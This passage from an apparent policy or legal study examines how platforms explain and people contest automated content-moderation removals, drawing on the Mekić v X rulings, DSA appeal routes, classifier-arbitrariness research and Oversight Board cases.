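Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, used the DSA and the GDPR against X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 he shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word "kinderporno". X's detection system flagged it, and his account and posts stopped appearing in searches. X did not tell him, and he found out from other users. Five days after restricting his account, X reviewed the post, decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. The mistake resembles the one in the running example, because the system treated a post about abuse as possible abuse.

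On 4 July 2024, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, decided the GDPR claim. X argued that the decision was not automated, because people had set the system's parameters. The court rejected this because no person with the power to change the outcome had taken part in this particular decision. A system that selected posts based on certain words had made it alone. The court found that the decision affected Mekić significantly, because he used the account professionally and because an association with child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. X therefore had to give him enough information to understand the reasons for the decision, and information that would help him contest it, such as the factors taken into account. He had not asked for the algorithm, and the court noted that his right of access would not have entitled him to it. The order carried a penalty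 of €4,000 for each day of delay beyond a month.

A day later, a small-claims judge of the same court ruled on the DSA claim, in the order translated as Court of Amsterdam (2024). The judge held that hiding a whole account is a restriction of visibility under Article 17. X's first reply was an automatic acknowledgement that did not specify a measure or give a reason. Its January 2024 letter identified the post, but did not state the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it. The judge found that X had breached Article 17.

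Mekić gained very little from the finding. The judge refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić now knew the reason and had claimed no harm from the breach. Mekić also didn't get a fuller statement, partly because he was already in court and no longer needed to be told about remedies. He received $1.87, the value of the subscription during the restriction. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as the first award of damages under the DSA, although the judge based it on breach of contract. If other courts take the same approach, a platform that sends late and incomplete reasons risks little from an individual user, at least under Article 17.

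Neither order specifies how to check that the factors X names are the ones its system used. This may not matter much for a word filter, since the user can guess the word. It matters more for a classifier, because a wrong list of factors could look as convincing as the right one.

A Belgian court also ruled against a hidden restriction. It found that Meta had breached the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by limiting a user's reach, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. Meta told users when they had broken its terms but did not tell them the specific consequences. The court stressed that its judgment does not automatically apply to other violations of Facebook's rules.

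### The American laws

Texas's HB 20, passed in 2021, requires large platforms that remove a user's content to notify the user and explain why. Florida's SB 7072, from the same year, requires much more. Within seven days, the platform must send a "thorough rationale" for the removal and a thorough explanation of any algorithm it used to flag the post. On its face, the requirement to explain the algorithm covers the features behind a score, which Article 17 does not cover.

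Two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions in 2022. The Eleventh Circuit held that Florida's explanation duty was probably unconstitutional. It noted that YouTube alone had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and that a platform could owe up to $100,000 for a notice that was not "thorough" enough. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas duty, which is simpler to meet.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set both judgments aside. NetChoice, a trade association, had challenged each law as a whole, and neither appeals court had examined all the services and activities that the laws might cover. The majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts in a feed according to its own standards, but it did not decide whether states can require individual explanations. The lower courts have to ask whether the duty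 to explain unduly burdens expression for each service covered. The Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court in November 2024 to establish the facts, and the Florida case also returned to its trial court.

In her concurring opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that if people decide which views to exclude and use an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice even when the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that has an AI tool remove "hateful" content and leaves a language model to determine what that means, because a human may not have made the expressive choice. Although she left the question open, it gives platforms a reason of their own to write detailed policies and keep evidence that the classifier follows them. That evidence would help show that the choice was theirs.

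### What platforms report

Online platforms have to send their statements of reasons to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024), analysed 156 million statements from two months. According to the platforms' own entries, automated systems both detected and decided most cases. X reported using no automation, although its automated system restricted Mekić's account in October 2023, soon after the database opened. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements from eight platforms with the companies' own transparency reports. They found a considerable share of the data inconsistent, with X's the worst. Any figure for the share of automated decisions therefore depends on platform declarations that may be wrong.

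Platforms rarely cite the law as the ground for a moderation decision. Irion and colleagues added up X's figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 1,506 measures based on illegality and 4,532,028 based on X's own terms. Users affected by measures based on those terms can't look up a statute or case law to find out what the rule means, so they depend on the platform's wording.

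*Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of the database, starts from the requirement that statements be "clear and specific". The database is poorly suited to testing this. Platforms must leave out personal data, so a researcher normally can't read the post and judge whether the reason fits it. Much of each entry is also chosen from fixed options. An entry for the running post might record hateful speech as the category, the platform's terms as the ground, and a fully automated decision. The entry for "Immigrants are disgusting" could be identical, so even a complete entry would not show that the platform had removed an objection as if it were an attack.

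Court records show more clearly the vagueness users encounter. In an email X said it sent Mekić in November 2023, the company wrote that its systems analyse posts that "may be associated with" child exploitation and "may restrict" their reach. He could not have told from this whether either had happened to him. In the GDPR case, the court held that information about a person's data should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly".

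### Two notices for the running post

Suppose the platform removes the running post automatically, under an invented policy whose section 4.2 bans describing immigrants as disgusting. This notice covers every item that applies:

> We have permanently removed your post of 3 March in all countries because it breaks section 4.2 of our Hateful Conduct policy. The post attacks people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Our automated systems found and removed the post. No other user reported it. You can complain to us, use an out-of-court dispute body or go to court.

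The writer can hardly answer this notice. It says that her post attacks people, and she can only reply that it doesn't, because she can't tell whether the platform misread her sentence or has a rule against repeating insults for any purpose. The notice might also fail the requirement to be as specific as reasonably possible. The Amsterdam judge gives little guidance on this, because X's messages left out some required items entirely.

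A more useful notice would use the results of the tests on the classifier:

> We have removed your post of 3 March, "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." Section 4.2 of our Hateful Conduct policy bans describing immigrants as disgusting, but allows posts that object to such descriptions. An automated classifier found and removed your post. No other user reported it, and none of our staff has read it. The classifier gave your post a high score because it contains the words "immigrants" and "disgusting" together. The score stayed high when we took out "stop", so the classifier did not take your objection into account. The removal is permanent and applies in all countries. If you were objecting to the description, you can tell us in a complaint. You can also use an out-of-court dispute body or go to court.

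She can now point to the exception and to the word the classifier ignored. The score and threshold can stay behind a link, as in the layered explanations the Dutch authority recommends.

A platform that could write this notice should not have removed the post, or at least should have sent it to a moderator first. The tests are therefore more useful before a removal than after it. Software can blank out each word, but the scores don't show that "stop" is the word that expresses the objection, so a person or another model would have to identify it. A simpler alternative is to put the same sentence in every notice, giving the share of harmless objections that the classifier wrongly flags in controlled tests. This would not explain the particular decision, but it would tell users how often such mistakes happen.

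A platform should include the sentence about the two words only if the claim has passed the faithfulness tests. Otherwise the longer notice could be worse than the short one, because the writer would use her complaint to dispute a reason that played no part in the removal.

### Volume, secrecy and gaming

Platforms object that they make too many decisions to explain each one properly. X made this argument in the small-claims case. The judge replied that X had offered no evidence that compliance was disproportionate, and that the DSA places additional duties on large platforms because of their size. The Eleventh Circuit gave the number of decisions much more weight, but the Florida law it reviewed imposed a different kind of duty because of its penalties and its requirement that platforms give an account of the algorithm.

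The totals also exaggerate the problem. Of X's 4,532,028 measures under its own terms in the Netherlands, 4,415,694 were automated actions against spam and platform manipulation. Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which probably covers much of this. The remaining measures, including those based on illegality, come to about 650 a day. At that scale, running a few altered versions of each post through a classifier would cost little. Article 17 doesn't require a person to check every explanation, which would cost far more.

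The second objection is that explanations reveal trade secrets. In the Austrian credit case, the CJEU held that a company can't decide this by itself but must submit the information it believes includes a trade secret to an authority or court, which weighs the interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal weighed them in April 2026, after X had given Mekić its internal moderation notes with large parts blacked out. The judges read the full notes and considered X's objections item by item. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X had to disclose its content labels, advertising labels and spam labels because it had described only general risks. It could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might show bot operators how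 fast its systems respond.

The Dutch government does not regard the ruling as a new interpretation of the GDPR. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, told parliament that it applies Article 15 to particular facts, but also shows that grounds for refusal succeed only in exceptional circumstances (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*).

The most serious objection to explaining hate-speech decisions is that users could game the classifier. Someone who learns that "disgusting" raises the score can misspell it or choose another insult. Irion and colleagues, who wrote in support of access, reply that moderation notes record results, not the detection logic, so one user's notes would hardly help anyone reconstruct the system. They accept that the risk grows as people ask for more detail about how a decision was made. The appeal ruling concerned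 labels attached to one account, so it offers only limited support for disclosing the features behind a classifier's score.

How much a notice helps someone evade the classifier depends on what it contains. A ranked list of weighted words, repeated over thousands of notices, would be a fairly good guide to avoiding detection. The second notice above reveals two words that anyone could have guessed, and that the classifier ignores objections. An abuser gains nothing by disguising an attack as an objection, because the classifier removes both. If the platform repaired the classifier so that objections lowered the score, the disguise could work, and the platform would have a better reason to keep the exact wording that lowers the score confidential. It could still tell users that objections are allowed and whether it had treated their post as one.

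## Contesting a classifier's decision

The writer of the running post now has the platform's notice and wants the post restored. In the European Union, she can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court. If the platform were Facebook, Instagram or Threads, she could also appeal to Meta's Oversight Board. Her chances at each stage depend largely on what she objects to.

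### Three objections to a removal

Her simplest argument is that her post doesn't break the rule. Section 4.2 of the platform's rules, invented for this example, allows posts that object to describing immigrants as disgusting. Anyone can settle the question by reading that section and her post, and no fact about the classifier's features or threshold would change the answer.

She could also argue that the classifier relied on something the rule doesn't mention. The invented test scores support this, because they hardly depend on whether the writer endorses the insult. But proving it would not be enough to get the post back, because the classifier removes "Immigrants are disgusting" for the same bad reason, and that removal is correct. Someone would still have to apply the rule to her post.

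A user whose post was removed could argue that the removal was arbitrary, because an equally accurate classifier would have left the post up. The outcome would then depend on a detail of training that has nothing to do with what she wrote or with the hate-speech rule.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens. They took the most accurate of eight popular toxicity classifiers, a relative of BERT, and repeated the last stage of its training 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the classifying step's starting weights and the order of the training posts. They discarded five versions that made too many errors compared with the original, then ran the other 35 on four text datasets.

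For 34.2 percent of the texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases, which overstates the problem. A single dissenting version is enough for a text to count, so the figure can only rise as researchers add versions. Their other measure is more informative. If k of M versions flag a text,

pairwise disagreement = 2 × k × (M − k) / [M × (M − 1)],

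which is the share of all pairs of versions that give the text different labels. Coin flips would produce about 50 percent. The average was 8.3 percent over all texts, or about 24 percent over the contested ones. Suppose 30 of the 35 versions would remove the running post and 5 would leave it up (invented figures). The formula then gives 25 percent, so this is roughly what a typical contested text looks like. Most versions agree, and a few don't.

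The researchers also retrained a second classifier 20 times and kept 16 versions. At least two of these versions disagreed on 23.9 percent of the texts, and any given pair disagreed on 6.9 percent on average. The 23.9 percent figure may be lower partly because there were fewer versions.

Versions of a platform's own classifier might disagree less often than this. The original version of the first classifier was right on 83.4 percent of the test texts from the collection it was trained on, but on only 58 to 68 percent of the texts in the other three, and the researchers chose collections designed to be difficult. Ambiguous wording can't account for all of the disagreement, because in separate tests the versions also disagreed about some sentences on which every human annotator had given the same answer. Disagreement also varied by the group attacked. Versions of the first classifier disagreed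 on about 35 percent of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 percent of texts attacking women or men.

Whether a removal is arbitrary does not settle whether it is wrong. If all 35 versions removed the running post because they had learned the same fault from the same data, the writer could not call the removal arbitrary, but she would still have a good complaint. Gomez and colleagues mention letting the versions vote as a way to reduce conflicting decisions. If 30 versions would remove her post and 5 would keep it, a vote would still remove it. Voting would help someone whose post only 5 versions would remove, if the platform had deployed one of those 5.

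Gomez and colleagues argue that randomness in a classifier's decision violates procedural fairness even when the outcome is right. That seems a good reason for a person to review the post. It is a much weaker reason to restore a post that plainly attacks immigrants, even if five versions of the classifier would have missed it.

### The complaint to the platform

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small companies, to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, and give the user a reasoned answer. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which cannot be made "solely on the basis of automated means".

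That limit applies to the complaint, so the original removal can still be fully automatic. The wording also doesn't guarantee that a moderator will read each complaint with an open mind. A platform could have a language model recommend an answer and an employee approve it a few seconds later. Whether this satisfies Article 20 probably depends on whether the employee could realistically have disagreed.

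At this stage the writer knows only what the notice contains. Even the short notice cites section 4.2, so if the exception is public she can write, "My post tells someone to stop calling immigrants disgusting. Section 4.2 allows posts that object to such descriptions." If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform has to reverse its decision without undue delay. She could add that the classifier probably ignored the word "stop", but she can't prove it, and the person reviewing her complaint doesn't need that explanation.

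Users can make a complaint like this only if the appeal system lets them explain it. In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. Meta denied breaching the Digital Services Act. If the Commission is right, users could register disagreement but could not argue that their post fell under an exception, which is usually the entire basis for an appeal over counter-speech.

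An appeal can also fail when the case seems easy to argue. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a video by the British fact-checking charity in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited its rule on violent and criminal behaviour and told the charity that automated systems had identified the violation. It rejected Full Fact's appeal without a meaningful explanation, and lifted the penalty on the account only after the charity had completed a quiz on the guidelines.

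Full Fact published its account on April 2, 2026, and by April 7 TikTok had reinstated the video and called the removal a moderation error. Full Fact suspected that the system had reacted to keywords or themes, but it could not test this, and it did not know whether a person had ever reviewed the video. It was right about the video without knowing how the classifier worked, but it seems to have needed publicity to get the video reinstated, and few users can generate that. Article 20 of the DSA would not have helped, because the DSA protects only users in the EU.

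### An outside dispute body

If the platform rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the writer choose any dispute body that a national regulator has certified. She pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the body's decision.

One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff ask the platform for the post and decide whether the removal was consistent with the platform's own policies. The writer would therefore again have to show that her post falls within the exception. The staff's procedure does not involve running the classifier.

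From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible, and made over 10,200 decisions (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The table shows results for some of the cases in which the centre could review the content.

| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: post removed | 77 | 45% |
| All policies: content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
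| Hate speech: post left up | 1,433 | 70% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The first row fits the running example. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 of those 77 removals (45 percent) and upheld 42. Because the sample is small, the underlying overturn rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 57 percent. The report does not separate removals by classifiers from removals by moderators, or show how many of the 77 involved hate speech.

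A user can win without anyone judging whether the post broke the rule. In 72 percent of all its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. For removed content, about two-thirds of the decisions were defaults. The average decision took 65 days, by which time most online conversations are over.

Platforms also don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok confirmed that it had implemented the decision. But the centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil-society organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. Most of those disputes asked for the removal of hateful posts, so they don't show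 how often platforms restore a post after losing a dispute.

### Why 45 percent is not an error rate

People who think the platform was wrong are more likely to dispute its decision, so the share of disputed removals that are overturned can differ widely from the share of all removals that were wrong. In an invented example, a platform removes one million posts for hate speech, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 40 of the wronged users and 48 users whose posts were correctly removed go to a dispute body that judges every case correctly, it will overturn 40 of the 88 removals, or 45 percent, although the platform's error rate is 2 percent. If wronged users rarely disputed decisions, the same 45 percent could result from a much higher error rate.

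Other kinds of selection also affect the overturn rate. A platform that corrects its obvious mistakes after the first complaint leaves the harder cases for the outside body, which lowers the rate. The body can also review only the posts that platforms supply. If platforms withheld cases they expected to lose, the true rate among eligible disputes would be higher than 45 percent, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

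The figure for posts left up is even easier to misread. *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content*, an article in the Irish LGBTQ+ outlet GCN, reported that platforms do not remove 70 percent of content reported as hate speech. The figure actually covers 1,433 disputed posts, all of which platforms had left up, and the centre thought that 70 percent of them should have come down. Organisations that specialise in recognising hate speech had probably submitted a large share of them. The figure excludes the many reports that platforms acted on or that nobody disputed.

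### The Oversight Board

A Meta user can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, which makes this route stronger than going to a dispute body. However, the Board selects a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives.

A Brazilian case shows how a user can appeal on the wrong grounds. In September 2025, a woman posted a series of nine images on Instagram about older lesbian couples whom others had described as just close friends. Two of the images used "sapatão", a slur for lesbians in Brazil. Meta removed a different image for hateful conduct. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, she explained in her appeal that lesbians like herself use the word to reclaim it. When the Board raised the case, Meta restored the image, mainly because it contained no slur.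 Meta added that the other images used the word in an explicitly positive way.

She had argued for an exception that the removed image may not have needed. A notice that named the word and the image would have shown her this without explaining a network's features. The Oversight Board does not say whether a person or a program removed the image. It published its decision on April 28, 2026 (Meta, *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, 2026), about seven months after she posted the images.

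On June 16, the Oversight Board (2026) described five more removals of posts that used slurs self-referentially or positively, and Meta again reversed the removals after the Board pointed them out. These short decisions have no value as precedent, so the next user in the same position has to argue the case anew.

Also in June, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed that Meta was right to permanently disable an account that had threatened a journalist, but it used the case to examine how Meta treats users who lose accounts. It had received more than 750 public comments, many from people who thought a machine had made the decision, sometimes even on appeal.

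The Board responded with principles for the whole industry, though it did not issue them as formal recommendations. It said companies should tell users what part automation played in reviewing their content and imposing a penalty, let them give written reasons for an appeal, and prioritise human review in edge cases. The last principle would help the writer of the post in the running example only if the platform recognised her post as an edge case, and the classifier's score of 0.91 does not indicate uncertainty.

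### Court

A court can issue a binding order for a platform to restore a post, pay damages or disclose evidence. The writer would normally claim that the platform broke its contract with her by removing a post its terms allow. As in the earlier stages, the judge can decide this from the terms and the post.

Court is also the only stage where an individual might obtain evidence about the system. X hid Mekić's account over a single word. He got a court order for information about the reasons, but he spent years in litigation and received only $1.87 for the restriction itself. Few people would find this worthwhile for a single removed remark.

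### Who can test the classifier

The evidence required differs greatly between the three objections.

| Objection | Evidence required | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The post doesn't break the rule | the post, its context and the policy | the user |
| The classifier relied on something outside the rule | scores for altered versions of the post | the platform, or an outsider who can query the classifier |
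| An equally accurate classifier would disagree | scores from several retrained versions | the platform, or an outsider with the training data and procedure |

An auditor might run thousands of controlled sentences through the platform's deployed classifier and never learn that training it with another random seed would have changed some of the results. Gomez and colleagues point out that these differences become visible only when someone compares several models.

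The DSA gives some outsiders access to at least the largest platforms, those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. The audit examines whether the platform complies with the Act. The Act doesn't prescribe tests with counter-speech or retrained models, but an auditor could choose to run them.

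Under Article 40, regulators can require these platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithmic systems. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks in the EU. They might ask for the scores and complaint results of removed posts, then check whether posts objecting to hate make up an unusual share of the reversals. This check would not require running the classifier, but it would reveal only mistakes that users had complained about.

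Dispute bodies have the cases, but Article 21 gives them no power to demand scores or altered runs, and many can't even obtain the post. The platform is by far the best placed to run these checks. It could train ten versions of its classifier once, score each post due for removal with all ten, and send the post to a moderator whenever the versions disagree. Retraining takes computing time (the experiments by Gomez and colleagues used hundreds of processor hours), but scoring a short post ten times takes little. With the invented split of 30 to 5, ten random versions would disagree about the example post roughly four times in five.

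### Explanation, human review and audit

Gomez and colleagues define an accountable model as one that people can understand, challenge, scrutinise and revise, and they consider explainability necessary for this but not sufficient. The Brazilian case supports a modest version of their view, since a user who doesn't know what a removal was based on may defend the wrong thing. But the case doesn't show that she needs to know how a network computed its score.

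Evelyn Douek (2022), a legal scholar, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulators should concentrate on how platforms design and run their moderation systems rather than on individual cases. Platforms make far too many decisions to treat each one as a small trial, which is how lawyers tend to picture moderation, and choices made in advance determine most of the results. Correcting errors one at a time does little to change those choices.

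The running example supports her on one point. With a threshold of 0.95, the post would have stayed up. The writer's appeal can't settle whether 0.80 is a sensible threshold. That depends on how many more hateful posts the platform would miss by raising it, and how many more harmless ones it would leave up. Working that out requires results for a large sample of posts.

In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, published eight recommendations that include both appeals and audits. It wants users to be able to provide context in appeals, and human moderators to decide them promptly. It also wants regular audits for bias, with particular attention to marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with little training data. It cites a leaked Meta figure that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content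 77 percent of the time. A user who won an appeal against one such deletion would not have discovered this pattern.

Human review also has limits. In the case of a protest poem from Argentina, the Oversight Board found it "virtually impossible" for the reviewer to see that the poem used slurs in a permissible way, because the reviewer could not view all the images. A person who receives only a post, without the comment it answers, could make a similar mistake. The work can also harm reviewers, who have to look at disturbing material. The first part of EFF's series describes sparing moderators this work as the main benefit of automation.

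Published error rates would help only if platforms broke them down by type of post. The DSA already requires platforms to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible rate of error, and the largest must report them for each official EU language. But suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of the posts a classifier removes are objections to hate, and that all of those removals are wrong. They would add only one percentage point to the share of wrongful removals, and readers could not tell from the total that every removal of an objection was a mistake. Users who post such objections need the error rate on harmless objections, measured on a random sample that people have labelled under the platform's own policy.

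Even the Oversight Board, which Meta set up, has struggled to obtain such figures. In September 2024, the Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately people and automated systems enforce its hate-speech rules, in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta first agreed to share global accuracy data with the Board confidentially, then postponed the assessment because it was changing its enforcement. By the time of the Brazilian decision, the Board had still not received the data. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for rigorous and continual evaluation of automated systems, especially for the users most at risk.

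Douek's critics and supporters could probably agree that a user trying to get a harmless post restored most needs the exact rule, the words that supposedly broke it, and a human reviewer with the full context and the power to reverse the decision. An explanation of the classifier adds little at that point, and the user can't check it. It is much more useful to engineers and auditors, who can test whether it is true and whether the same fault affects other posts.

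Individual appeals are still needed alongside audits, because an audit would not restore the writer's post and auditors may not think to test for a mistake that no one has reported. Appeals can supply those reports. Appeals Centre Europe gave EU authorities examples from its disputes for a report on systemic risks, and Article 35 of the DSA lists implementing dispute bodies' decisions as one way large platforms can reduce such risks. A platform could use its internal appeals similarly by recording why it reversed each removal. If the reviewer marks the writer's post as "objection mistaken for attack", engineers can add it to their test sentences, write variants, and find out how many other people's posts the classifier has removed for the same reason.
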